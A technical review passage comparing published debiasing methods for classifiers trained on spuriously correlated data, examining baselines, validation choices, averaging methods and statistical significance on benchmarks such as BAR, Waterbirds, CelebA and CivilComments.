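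A test photograph therefore lacks the typical place of its own action, but it need not show the typical place of another. For example, it might show someone climbing ice. A classifier that uses only the place can get such an image right by luck, and one that always answers "diving" scores 24%. Nam and colleagues assume that most test images are bias-conflicting. The test set leaves out typical scenes, so it can't measure whether a method loses accuracy on them.

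BAR came without a validation set, so later researchers had to make their own. It also lacks bias-conflicting training images, which makes any gain from Learning from Failure harder to explain. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra weight the method gives to relatively hard training images. These may be photographs in which the place is hard to recognise.

### Versions with bias-conflicting training images

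Later researchers made versions of BAR that include some bias-conflicting training images. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents three, with the following numbers of images.

| Split | Bias-aligned | Conflicting, 1% version | Conflicting, 5% version | Conflicting, 20% version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,493 | 13 | 76 | 370 |
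| Validation | 168 | 6 | 7 | 41 |
| Test | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 |

The bias-aligned images total 1,941, the size of the original training set. The bias-conflicting images in the 20% version total 691, but the original test set has only 654, so some must be new or appear in more than one split.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, also use versions with 1% and 5% bias-conflicting training images, but they test only on bias-conflicting images. Even results listed for the original version may involve a few bias-conflicting training images, since methods based on reweighting typically add 1% of bias-conflicting images from the test set to the training data, according to Tiwari and Shenoy.

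These additions raise ERM's accuracy substantially. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy on bias-conflicting test images was 64.8% with 13 bias-conflicting training images, 82.7% with 76 and 90.5% with 370. Going from 13 to 76 images raised accuracy by about 18 points, whereas none of the debiasing methods they tested on the 1% version gained more than 2 points over ERM.

### The reported gains

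The table gives results published between 2020 and 2024. Each score is for either the original test set or bias-conflicting test images only. LfF is Learning from Failure, and BE is its bias-amplifying extension. Gains are calculated from unrounded scores where the papers give them.

| Method | Reported by | Backbone | Version | Data used to choose the model | ERM | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
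| LfF | Nam and colleagues | ResNet-18 | original | not specified | 51.9% | 63.0% | +11.1 |
| Diverse models, ensemble of 64 | Teney and colleagues | frozen ResNet-50 | original | no choice among the 64 | 63.1% | 66.1% | +3.0 |
| Diverse models, best of 64 | Teney and colleagues | frozen ResNet-50 | original | test set (oracle) | 64.9% | 67.1% | +2.2 |
| SIFER | Tiwari and Shenoy | ResNet-18 | original | 20% of the training set | 35.3% | 65.8% | +30.4 |
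| SIFER | Tiwari and Shenoy | ResNet-18 | original | 20% of the test set | 51.9% | 72.1% | +20.2 |
| LfF | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 1% | no validation set described | 68.0% | 68.3% | +0.3 |
| LfF + BE | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 1% | no validation set described | 68.0% | 71.7% | +3.7 |
| LfF | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 5% | no validation set described | 79.3% | 80.3% | +0.9 |
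| LfF + BE | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 5% | no validation set described | 79.3% | 82.0% | +2.7 |
| LfF | Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1% | biased validation set with bias labels | 64.8% | 65.4% | +0.6 |
| BE | Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1% | biased validation set with bias labels | 64.8% | 66.1% | +1.3 |
| LfF | Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5% | biased validation set with bias labels | 82.7% | 82.4% | −0.4 |
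| BE | Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5% | biased validation set with bias labels | 82.7% | 84.4% | +1.7 |

Only the first SIFER row clearly meets the restriction to in-distribution validation data with class labels. With the ensemble, a developer doesn't have to choose among its members but still has to set the strength of the diversity penalty.

Lee and colleagues choose models by their "align-conflict score", the harmonic mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting validation images. To compute it, someone has to label each validation image as one or the other. The score is also very noisy on BAR, because the 5% version has only seven bias-conflicting validation images. If a model gets 98% of the bias-aligned images right, getting six of those seven right instead of five raises its score from 83% to 91%.

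Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, ETF-Debias, which uses labels of the spurious attribute. During training, it gives the network a ready-made feature that encodes this attribute, so the network is less likely to learn the attribute from the image. It scored 72.8% on the 1% version and 83.7% on the 5% version, 4.8 and 4.3 points above ERM. This suggests that even a method that uses such labels may gain only a few points on these versions.

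### What SIFER's 3.2% refers to

Tiwari and Shenoy summarise their BAR result as a relative gain of 3.2% over baselines. This figure most closely matches SIFER's gain over DebiAN, the best earlier method in the half of their table that uses out-of-distribution validation data. SIFER scores 72.08% and DebiAN 69.88%, a gain of 2.2 points, or 3.15% in relative terms.

SIFER gains 20.2 points over ERM in that half of the table and 30.4 points in the half with in-distribution validation data. The 20.2-point gain uses an old baseline, since the ERM score of 51.85% and its standard deviation of 5.92 match those Nam and colleagues reported three years earlier.

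The ERM score of 35.3% in the other half is far below what others report for BAR. Weaker pretraining might explain it, since ERM scores 60.9% in the same half when it starts from self-supervised features. SIFER, which starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, gains 4.9 points over that stronger ERM result, although the two networks learned their starting features differently.

Two other scores in the table, both for diverse models, are misleading. The table lists 64.4% with in-distribution validation data and 67.1% with out-of-distribution data, but these match the average and the best accuracy of the 64 models in the experiment by Teney and colleagues. The average involves no model selection, and finding the best model uses the whole test set. Both scores also come from a larger network, as Tiwari and Shenoy point out.

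Using about 131 out-of-distribution test images for validation raised SIFER's accuracy from 65.8% to 72.1%. These images led the search to a shallower auxiliary classifier and to forgetting every 30 training steps instead of every 70.

### Stronger baselines and smaller gains

Learning from Failure's 11-point gain on the original version of BAR shrinks when the baseline is better. Ahn and colleagues measured 63.2% for ERM on BAR and 64.4% for Learning from Failure, a gain of 1.3 points. In the same experiment, Just Train Twice gained 0.5 points and Ahn and colleagues' own gradient-based method gained 2.2.

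Teney and colleagues similarly found that an ordinary classifier on frozen ResNet-50 features scored 62.0% on average, only a point below Learning from Failure's original result with a fully trained ResNet-18. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) also reports a higher ERM score than two earlier papers did. Its proposed method for weighting examples beats Learning from Failure and the method of Ahn and colleagues on BAR, and it argues that the method's gain over ERM can't come from a weak baseline.

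The diversity penalty explains only part of the gain from diverse models. Teney and colleagues also tried spectral decoupling, which penalizes large logits and doesn't compare the models with one another. The table gives accuracy for collections of 64 models.

| Training | Average single model | Ensemble | Best model (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on large logits | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
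| Diversity penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The logit penalty accounts for 2.1 points of the ensemble's 3.0-point gain, and for nearly all of the gain in the other two columns. A developer who wanted a single model for BAR would have had little reason to train a diverse collection. Teney and colleagues see an advantage in a varied collection because it offers several solutions to choose from, whereas a single penalty may not suit the task.

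### Two ERM scores on the 5% version

Wang and colleagues report 79.3% accuracy for ERM on the 5% version, while Lee and colleagues report 90.9% in their main results. Most of the difference comes from the test sets. Half of the test images Lee and colleagues use are bias-aligned, and ERM classifies 99.0% of those and 82.7% of the bias-conflicting half correctly, for a mean of 90.9%.

The remaining 3.4-point gap could come from the different backbones, the use of bias labels to choose the model, or chance. On the 1% version, the order is reversed, with 68.0% for Wang and colleagues and 64.8% for Lee and colleagues.

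Including bias-aligned test images also makes gains look smaller. On the 5% version, bias amplification improves accuracy by 1.7 points on bias-conflicting images but by only 0.6 points on the mixed test set.

### Which gains exceed the sampling error?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different accuracy. For a true accuracy p and n test images, the standard error is

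$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.63 and BAR's 654 test images, this is 1.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points either way.

Two classifiers tested on the same images share some of this error, because an unusually hard set of images lowers both scores. What matters is the share d of images that exactly one of them gets right. If the difference between their accuracies is δ, its standard error is

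$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

Published accuracies aren't enough to calculate d, so the table gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the 95% level for three plausible values of d. The calculation leaves out δ², which is small here. The middle row is for Wang and colleagues' test set, whose class accuracies are consistent with a total of about 569 images.

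| Test images | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 654 (original) | 2.4 points | 3.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 569 (Wang and colleagues) | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 280 (Lee and colleagues, conflicting half) | 3.7 points | 5.2 points | 6.4 points |

These limits apply to single training runs. Averaging over several runs lowers them somewhat, but all the runs use the same test images, so part of the error remains. The papers' standard deviations measure only the variation between runs.

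The original gain of Learning from Failure and both of SIFER's gains over ERM are well above these limits. They are uncertain because of the baselines. The Learning from Failure gain is also uncertain because it comes from only three training runs, across which ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. SIFER's 6.3-point improvement with out-of-distribution validation data also exceeds the limits.

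The ensemble's gain of 3.0 points amounts to about 20 images. It is statistically significant only if the images that one ensemble gets right and the other gets wrong make up at most 15% of the test set. Such a low rate is possible because both ensembles use the same frozen features.

Most other differences are too small. SIFER's lead of 2.2 points over DebiAN amounts to about 14 images, and its lead of 1.4 points over diverse models to about nine. The three gains Ahn and colleagues report are below even the lowest limit for the original test set.

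The same holds for every gain Lee and colleagues found on the 1% and 5% versions. But SoftCon, the contrastive method, had a clearly significant loss, scoring almost 8 points below ERM on both versions.

### Gains and losses by action

Wang and colleagues report accuracy for each action. The test image counts in the table below are inferred from those accuracies. For example, every fishing accuracy on the 1% version is a multiple of 1/108, which is consistent with three runs on 36 images each. The two calculated means show how much the overall result depends on the averaging method.

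| Action | Test images | ERM, 1% | LfF, 1% | LfF + BE, 1% | ERM, 5% | LfF, 5% | LfF + BE, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 91 | 75.5% | 72.5% | 82.8% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 86.8% |
| Diving | 135 | 52.6% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Fishing | 36 | 75.0% | 69.4% | 63.0% | 79.6% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Racing | 117 | 85.5% | 79.8% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| Throwing | 71 | 48.4% | 40.8% | 43.4% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 55.7% |
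| Vaulting | 119 | 71.2% | 71.1% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 80.7% | 82.1% |
| Mean of the six classes | | 68.0% | 66.8% | 69.5% | 79.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean weighted by images | | 67.8% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Reported average | | 68.0% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 80.3% | 82.0% |

The reported averages don't seem to be calculated the same way. ERM's match the plain mean of the six classes, while those of Learning from Failure match the mean weighted by the number of images in each class. On the 5% version, Learning from Failure loses about 1 point to ERM if both scores use the same kind of mean, instead of gaining 0.9 points as the reported averages suggest. The gain from adding bias amplification falls from 2.7 points to about half a point. On the 1% version, that gain is 1.5 points by the plain mean and 3.9 by the weighted one.

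With 1% bias-conflicting examples, Learning from Failure improves on ERM only for diving. It classifies about 20 more diving images correctly and about 17 fewer images of other actions. It may simply predict "diving" more often, which would raise accuracy on that class and lower it on the others. Bias amplification improves on climbing, diving and vaulting but loses accuracy on the other three actions.

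These patterns may not be stable. In Nam and colleagues' original experiment, Learning from Failure beat ERM on all six actions. Accuracy on climbing rose from 59.1% to 79.4%, which accounts for about 3 of the 11 points gained overall, but ERM's accuracy on climbing had a standard deviation of 17.5 points between runs. Results on small classes are also unreliable. The standard error for 36 fishing images is about 7 points, so even the 12-point loss with bias amplification could be chance.

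Throwing is the hardest action in both papers. Raising the share of bias-conflicting training images from 1% to 5% improves ERM's accuracy by 33 points on diving but only 4 on throwing. ETF-Debias reaches 50.2% and 53.1% on throwing, even though it uses labels of the spurious attribute. The background may therefore not be the main difficulty. Throwing combines several movements, which may be hard for a network to recognise in any setting.

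## How large are the gains on the other standard benchmarks?

Methods that use no group labels for training or model selection raise worst-group accuracy over ERM by about 6 to 29 points on Waterbirds and 6 to 46 points on CelebA. There are far fewer such results for CivilComments. GERNE is the only method in the table below with a score there, and it does no better than ERM.

The table lists each score next to the ERM score from the same paper. It omits Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure because they depend on group-labelled validation data. Luo and colleagues list the two methods' CelebA scores without such data as 40.6% and 24.4%, both below ERM.

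DISC looks for visual concepts whose relation to the label is unstable and changes the training data to reduce their influence. ASPIRE uses language models to find misleading features in image captions and then generates images without those features. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes POTER, which gives more weight to training images that resemble a reference set. POTER normally needs group labels for the validation data, but the paper also tests a version without group labels on Waterbirds.

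The worst-group columns give the ERM score and the method's score in percent, and the gain in percentage points. The average columns give the change in average accuracy. The last row is a supervised method, included for comparison.

| Method | Reported by | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
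| uLA | Tsirigotis and colleagues | 72.6 → 86.1 (+13.5) | −5.8 | 47.2 → 86.5 (+39.3) | −1.7 | – |
| MaskTune | Tsirigotis and colleagues | 72.6 → 86.4 (+13.8) | −4.3 | 47.2 → 78.0 (+30.8) | −4.3 | – |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | Tsirigotis and colleagues | 72.6 → 78.5 (+5.9) | +0.2 | 47.2 → 78.9 (+31.7) | −7.6 | – |
| GERNE | Asaad and colleagues | 69.1 → 89.9 (+20.8) | not given | 57.6 → 74.2 (+16.6) | not given | 63.2 → 63.1 (−0.1) |
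| Branching network | Garg and colleagues | 63.3 → 88.0 (+24.7) | −4.5 | 40.3 → 86.1 (+45.8) | −7.3 | – |
| ExMap | Garg and colleagues | 63.3 → 92.5 (+29.2) | −1.3 | 40.3 → 84.4 (+44.1) | −3.9 | – |
| GEORGE | Garg and colleagues | 63.3 → 76.2 (+12.9) | −1.6 | 40.3 → 53.7 (+13.4) | −1.1 | – |
| POTER, label-free version | Jo and colleagues | 62.6 → 89.3 (+26.7) | not given | – | – | – |
| SAGE | Luo and colleagues | 73.2 → 89.5 (+16.3) | +2.7 | 44.6 → 85.7 (+41.1) | −5.4 | – |
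| DISC | Luo and colleagues | 73.2 → 88.7 (+15.5) | +3.0 | – | – | – |
| ASPIRE | Luo and colleagues | 73.2 → 78.7 (+5.5) | not given | 44.6 → 50.5 (+5.9) | not given | – |
| Concept suppression | Vitry and colleagues | 45.9 → 63.8 (+17.9) | +4.3 | 43.4 → 53.8 (+10.4) | −0.4 | – |
| Group DRO, with all group labels | Jo and colleagues | 62.6 → 90.6 (+28.0) | −4.6 | 47.7 → 89.3 (+41.6) | −2.3 | 58.6 → 69.0 (+10.4) |

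Several methods come within a few points of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. But the table doesn't show how strong each ERM network was, what the validation images contained, or how much of the gain came from balancing the classes, all of which affect how to interpret the results.

### The spread of ERM baselines

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 62.6% to 73.2% in the table, excluding the smaller network that Vitry and colleagues used. Kumar's single run was lower, at 57.3%. Tsirigotis and colleagues list a higher figure, 86.7%, for an ERM network chosen with group-labelled validation data.

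The choice of baseline can therefore make the same result look like a large gain or no gain at all. uLA's 86.1% on Waterbirds is 23.5 points above the ERM score that Jo and colleagues give, 13.5 points above the one in its own paper, and 0.6 points below the ERM network chosen with group labels. On CelebA, the branching network has a larger gain than uLA (45.8 points against 39.3) only because its ERM baseline is lower (40.3% against 47.2%). Its final accuracy is slightly lower than uLA's.

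Taking both scores from one paper helps, but it doesn't guarantee that both networks were trained the same way. Garg and colleagues ran their own method and copied the Waterbirds and CelebA scores of ERM, GEORGE and ExMap from earlier papers. Asaad and colleagues also copied their baseline scores, but they took them from a benchmark study and adopted its settings.

Results for supervised baselines also vary. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 88.3% for DFR on CelebA, but Luo and colleagues got 62.8% when they refitted the last layer on a real group-balanced set of 728 images. They attribute the low score partly to leaving out two steps of the original method, repeated sampling of the balanced set and a penalty on the weights.

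Chance adds to the spread. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs in Asaad and colleagues' results, and 4.2 points in Luo and colleagues'. The first figure implies a standard error of 2.7 points for the mean, so GERNE's gain of 20.8 points is uncertain by at least 5 points either way.

On CelebA, uLA, the branching network and SAGE reach worst-group accuracies of 86.5%, 86.1% and 85.7%, which are too close to rank the methods. The test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so each one changes worst-group accuracy by 0.56 points, and the standard error at 86% accuracy is 2.6 points. The highest and lowest scores differ by the equivalent of one or two photographs.

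Debiasing brought almost no gain on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Garg and colleagues measured how well each network separates malignant from benign lesions on images without patches. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.922 for ERM, 0.924 for the branching network and 0.923 for group DRO. The patches may be spurious, but relying on them evidently did little to lower the ERM network's score on this test.

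### What the Waterbirds validation images contribute

The balanced Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. POTER shows how much a method can improve by using such a set without group labels.

POTER compares the training images with a reference set, one class at a time. It represents every image by the features φ of a network pretrained on general photographs and solves an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images onto the reference images. Let class k have n_k training images x_i and m_k reference images x′_j. If π_ij is the weight moved from x_i to x′_j, the problem is

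$$\min_{\pi \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(x'_j)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_k}, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{m_k}$$

In practice, Jo and colleagues add a small term that makes the problem faster to solve. The solution comes with a number f_i for each training image, its dual potential, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight. The image's weight in training is then

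$$w_i \propto \exp(-f_i/\tau)$$

where τ controls how uneven the weights are. Jo and colleagues rescale the weights so that every class has the same total, cap the largest ones, and train an ordinary network with them.

Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, but only half of those in the reference set are. Then 45% of the weight has to move from images with water to images with land, which makes the transport cost high. Giving more weight to images of waterbirds on land would reduce the transport cost, so these images get a low f_i and a high w_i. If 95% of the reference waterbirds were on water too, almost no weight would have to move between backgrounds, and the method would not favor either kind of image.

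In the normal version of POTER, the reference set contains only the bias-conflicting images, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so building it requires group labels. Relative to uniform weighting, the average weights are 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. Given the group sizes, the bias-conflicting images receive about 36% of the total weight, up from 5% under uniform weighting. Worst-group accuracy is 90.9%.

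The label-free version uses the whole validation set as the reference and picks its settings by average validation accuracy. It reaches 89.3%, only 1.6 points less. Jo and colleagues say this result probably benefits from the validation set's balanced coverage of the groups, so it counts here as a result with an out-of-distribution validation set.

The paper gives no label-free result for CelebA, where the validation set has nearly the same composition as the training set. Men make up 6.0% of the blond people in the validation data and 5.7% in the training data. The transport problem would have almost no difference in group proportions to correct, so the method would do little more than balance the classes.

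A small number of group labels might be a realistic substitute. POTER still reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with a random tenth of its normal reference set, about 60 images. But these images were all bias-conflicting, and a developer would have to look through about 1,200 images to find 60 of them in data as biased as the training set. Jo and colleagues also still used the full group-labelled validation set to choose the settings.

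DFR also benefits from the validation images, and more directly, because it trains its last layer on them. Asaad and colleagues list it at 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels. GERNE is only 0.9 points higher, so on this dataset simply refitting the last layer on the validation images works about as well as a much more elaborate method that uses them for model selection.

This may also explain why ExMap's 92.5% is higher than the 90.7% that Garg and colleagues list for group DRO with full group labels. ExMap ends with a DFR-style refit of the last layer. If that refit uses the validation images, as DFR does, part of the score comes from the balance of those images rather than from ExMap's clusters of heat maps.

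MaskTune and SAGE are a cleaner test because neither uses the validation images. MaskTune still scores 86.4% and SAGE 89.5%, although SAGE uses a pretrained image generator.

Most of SAGE's gain comes from refitting the last layer on its generated balanced set, as Luo and colleagues found when they tested this step and the additional training images separately.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
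|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| ERM with images generated from the class name alone | 70.5% | 44.1% |
| ERM with images generated from rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% |
| ERM, then refit on the generated balanced set | 88.6% | 82.6% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% |

The refit rows show the best result from three sizes of the generated set. The other two sizes gave 84.1% and 85.9% on Waterbirds, and 80.2% and 79.5% on CelebA. All four are far above what the additional training images achieved.

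### How much does class balancing explain?

A developer can balance the classes with class labels alone, without any theory about which feature is spurious. Class balancing is therefore a baseline that every method in this setting should beat. Asaad and colleagues list several versions from the earlier benchmark study, all chosen by worst-class validation accuracy:

- Resampling draws equally often from every class.
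- Square-root reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by 1/√n_y, where n_y is the size of its class, and so corrects only part of the imbalance.
- Classifier retraining first trains the network as usual and then refits the classifier on class-balanced data. A variant reweights the examples instead of resampling them.

The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
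|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% |
| Square-root reweighting | 71.0% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| Classifier retraining, reweighted | 76.3% | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% |
| GERNE | 89.9% | 74.2% | 63.1% |

Resampling the classes does as well as GERNE on CelebA. On CivilComments, four of the five other methods beat both GERNE and ERM. GERNE clearly beats class balancing only on Waterbirds, where DFR nearly matches it. Averaged over the three datasets, GERNE and DFR both gain 12.4 points over ERM, and classifier retraining gains 7.9.

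#### CelebA

Class balancing helps on CelebA even though it doesn't weaken the correlation between hair colour and gender. The training set has 138,503 people without blond hair and 24,267 with it, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.7 for both men and women.

| | Not blond : blond, original | Not blond : blond, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 48.2 : 1 | 8.4 : 1 |
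| Women | 3.1 : 1 | 0.5 : 1 |

The odds of being blond are 15 times as high for women as for men in both columns, so a network can still benefit from using gender. But it no longer starts from odds of 48 to 1 against a man being blond, so it needs less evidence from the hair to classify a blond man correctly. The drawback is more errors on women without blond hair, since the network now starts from odds that favour "blond" for every woman.

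uLA, the branching network and SAGE all reach about 86% on CelebA, 12 points above class resampling. This suggests that they do more than balance the classes, but the comparison is between papers with different ERM networks. None of the three papers includes a class-balanced ERM network in its main comparison. If resampling also reached 74.1% in the setting of Tsirigotis and colleagues, it would account for about 27 of uLA's 39 points.

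#### CivilComments

According to Jo and colleagues, CivilComments is largely a problem of class imbalance. Neutral comments outnumber toxic ones for each of the eight identities. The table shows the training set counts for four of these identities.

| Identity mentioned | Neutral | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 24,292 | 2,446 | 9% |
| Female | 31,282 | 4,962 | 14% |
| White | 12,016 | 4,682 | 28% |
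| Black | 6,785 | 3,111 | 31% |

A network that predicts "neutral" too often will do badly on toxic comments, whichever identity they mention. In Waterbirds and CelebA, by contrast, one group in a class is much smaller than the other, and balancing the classes doesn't change that ratio.

An experiment by Jo and colleagues supports this account. They flipped a random 30% of the training labels and tested AFR, whose example weights also balance the classes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds, but only from 66.2% to 63.3% on CivilComments. With these labels, tuning on the group-labelled validation data selected settings that weight examples almost equally within each class. AFR was then little more than class-balanced retraining, which on CivilComments still nearly matched AFR's accuracy without the flipped labels.

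Full resampling does worse than ERM there, while square-root reweighting does better, probably because full balancing overcorrects. If 10% of all comments are toxic, resampling multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 9, and square-root reweighting multiplies them by 3. For comments that mention black people, the odds rise from 0.46 to 4.1 with resampling and to 1.4 with square-root reweighting. After full resampling, a network that uses the mention of an identity would then call many neutral comments about black people toxic, and these comments could become the new worst group.

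On CivilComments, square-root reweighting reaches 68.6%, only 2 points below the 70.6% that Asaad and colleagues list for group DRO with all group labels. GERNE reaches 74.7% with those labels, so group information can still help, but its label-free version doesn't recover this information.

The class-balancing results are also selective, because Asaad and colleagues included the three best methods for each dataset from a longer list in the earlier study. Resampling is the best of the four versions on CelebA but the worst on CivilComments, and a developer without group labels would not know in advance which version to use. Classifier retraining is the safest choice in this table because it beats ERM by at least 4.6 points on every dataset.

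### The cost in average accuracy

On CelebA, average accuracy falls for every method with a reported average, by between 0.4 and 7.6 points. uLA and the branching network have almost the same worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy falls by 1.7 points with uLA and by 7.3 with the branching network.

Compared with the ERM networks in their respective papers, uLA correctly classifies about 71 more of the 180 blond men in the test set, and the branching network about 82 more. But across all 19,962 test images, uLA makes about 340 more errors than ERM, and the branching network about 1,460 more. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to fail one group consistently than to spread errors more evenly.

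The averages for Waterbirds are harder to compare because only some papers weight the groups by their training proportions. The ERM figures of 97.3% must be weighted averages. Waterbirds on land make up 642 of the 5,794 test images, so a network with 72.6% accuracy on that group would classify only 97.0% of the test images correctly even if it made no other mistakes.

The ERM average of 90.8% from Luo and colleagues appears to be unweighted. This would explain why SAGE appears to improve average accuracy by 2.7 points while other methods reduce it, because a less biased network should have a higher unweighted average on a test set where half of each class is bias-conflicting. DISC's apparent gain of 3.0 points is even less certain, since Luo and colleagues took its score from another paper.

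The branching network's loss of 4.5 points may be based on comparing an unweighted average with a weighted one. Garg and colleagues report that after its first round of training, the network has a worst-group accuracy of 18.6% and an average accuracy of only 59.9%. A network that relies on the background would normally have a much higher weighted average, because bias-aligned images carry 95% of the weight. If their averages are unweighted, comparing them with ERM's weighted score of 97.3% exaggerates the loss.

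On CivilComments, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points but lowers average accuracy by 2.2 points. Asaad and colleagues don't report average accuracy for square-root reweighting or GERNE, so how they affect it is unknown.

### Correcting a network without retraining it

Garg and colleagues found that training time on a single H100 GPU differed widely between methods. On CelebA, GEORGE took 337 minutes, ExMap 70 and the branching network 42. On Waterbirds, the branching network took 28 minutes and *Just Train Twice* took 567, because it repeats each flagged image 50 times.

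The method of Vitry and colleagues requires no training beyond the ERM network, so it takes the least compute of the methods compared. It starts from the concepts described earlier (patterns in the network's activations) and their bias scores. It then merges near-duplicate concepts from different classes and flags those with a score above 0.55.

For a new image, let a be the activations just before the final layer, w_k the pattern of concept k, and u_k ≥ 0 the amount of that concept in the image. The method subtracts the set B of flagged concepts and restores the original length of the activation vector:

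$$a_{\text{sup}} = a - \sum_{k \in B} u_k w_k, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{sup}}\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a_{\text{sup}} \rVert_2}$$

The unchanged final layer then classifies a_new. For example, if a concept represents open water, the classifier no longer receives that evidence for "waterbird".

The table gives test accuracy over ten networks. As a control, Vitry and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

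| Dataset | Correction | Average | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | none | 82.1% | 69.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds | flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | random concepts removed | 84.8% | 66.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | none | 95.3% | 81.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | flagged concepts removed | 94.9% | 86.4% | 53.8% |
| CelebA | random concepts removed | 94.1% | 79.3% | 45.4% |

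On Waterbirds, removing the flagged concepts clearly beats removing random ones. The evidence is weaker on CelebA, because the worst-group result for random removal varied greatly between networks (±17.9 points). The corrected CelebA networks improved on the uncorrected ones, but it is less clear that choosing the right concepts was the reason.

The starting point on Waterbirds was also low. Vitry and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the usual ResNet-50. The correction raised the network's score to 63.8%, about the level of the weaker ERM networks in the main table. It is unclear whether a stronger network would gain as much.

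The Waterbirds result also depends on some information about the bias. Vitry and colleagues set the threshold of 0.55 after using masks that separate the bird from its surroundings to check which concepts covered mostly background. They describe the images used to find the concepts as biased, but took them from the validation split, which is balanced in its standard form. The CelebA test is stricter in one respect, because they reused the Waterbirds settings without further tuning.

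On Colored MNIST, however, the correction lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0% when the images used to find the concepts had the same bias as the training data. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape share the same directions in the network's activations, so removing one also removes part of the other.

A developer who can change the final layer can refit it with little more effort than concept suppression takes. Without group labels, DFR gained 16.1 points on CelebA in Asaad and colleagues' results, compared with 10.4 for concept suppression. The two experiments used different ERM networks and versions of the dataset, but they give no evidence that leaving the weights unchanged works better. Concept suppression is mainly useful for networks that a developer can run and inspect but not modify.

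## What does the size of the gain depend on?

The gain over ERM is largest when ERM does badly but the training data or a pretrained network contains enough information to do better. It shrinks when ERM is already close to the accuracy it would reach on unbiased data. If the bias is weak or affects few examples, several well-known methods do worse than ERM.

### The share of bias-conflicting examples

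With Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, researchers can vary the share of bias-conflicting training examples while keeping everything else the same. The table gives group-balanced accuracies listed by Asaad and colleagues, who took all scores except GERNE's from an earlier paper. LfF is Learning from Failure, JTT is *Just Train Twice*, and DFA swaps features between images. LC (logit correction) adjusts the logits much as uLA does, but trains its biased network alongside the final one.

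| Dataset, conflicting share | ERM | LfF | JTT | DFA | LC | GERNE | GERNE's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 77.3% | +42.1 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 62.9% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% | +31.9 |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 87.4% | +21.6 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 91.0% | +8.8 |
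| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 24.7% | 29.8% | 34.6% | 39.9% | +16.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 26.9% | 36.5% | 37.3% | 45.6% | +19.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 41.8% | 47.8% | 50.2% | +20.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 42.2% | 51.1% | 54.6% | 56.5% | +17.1 |

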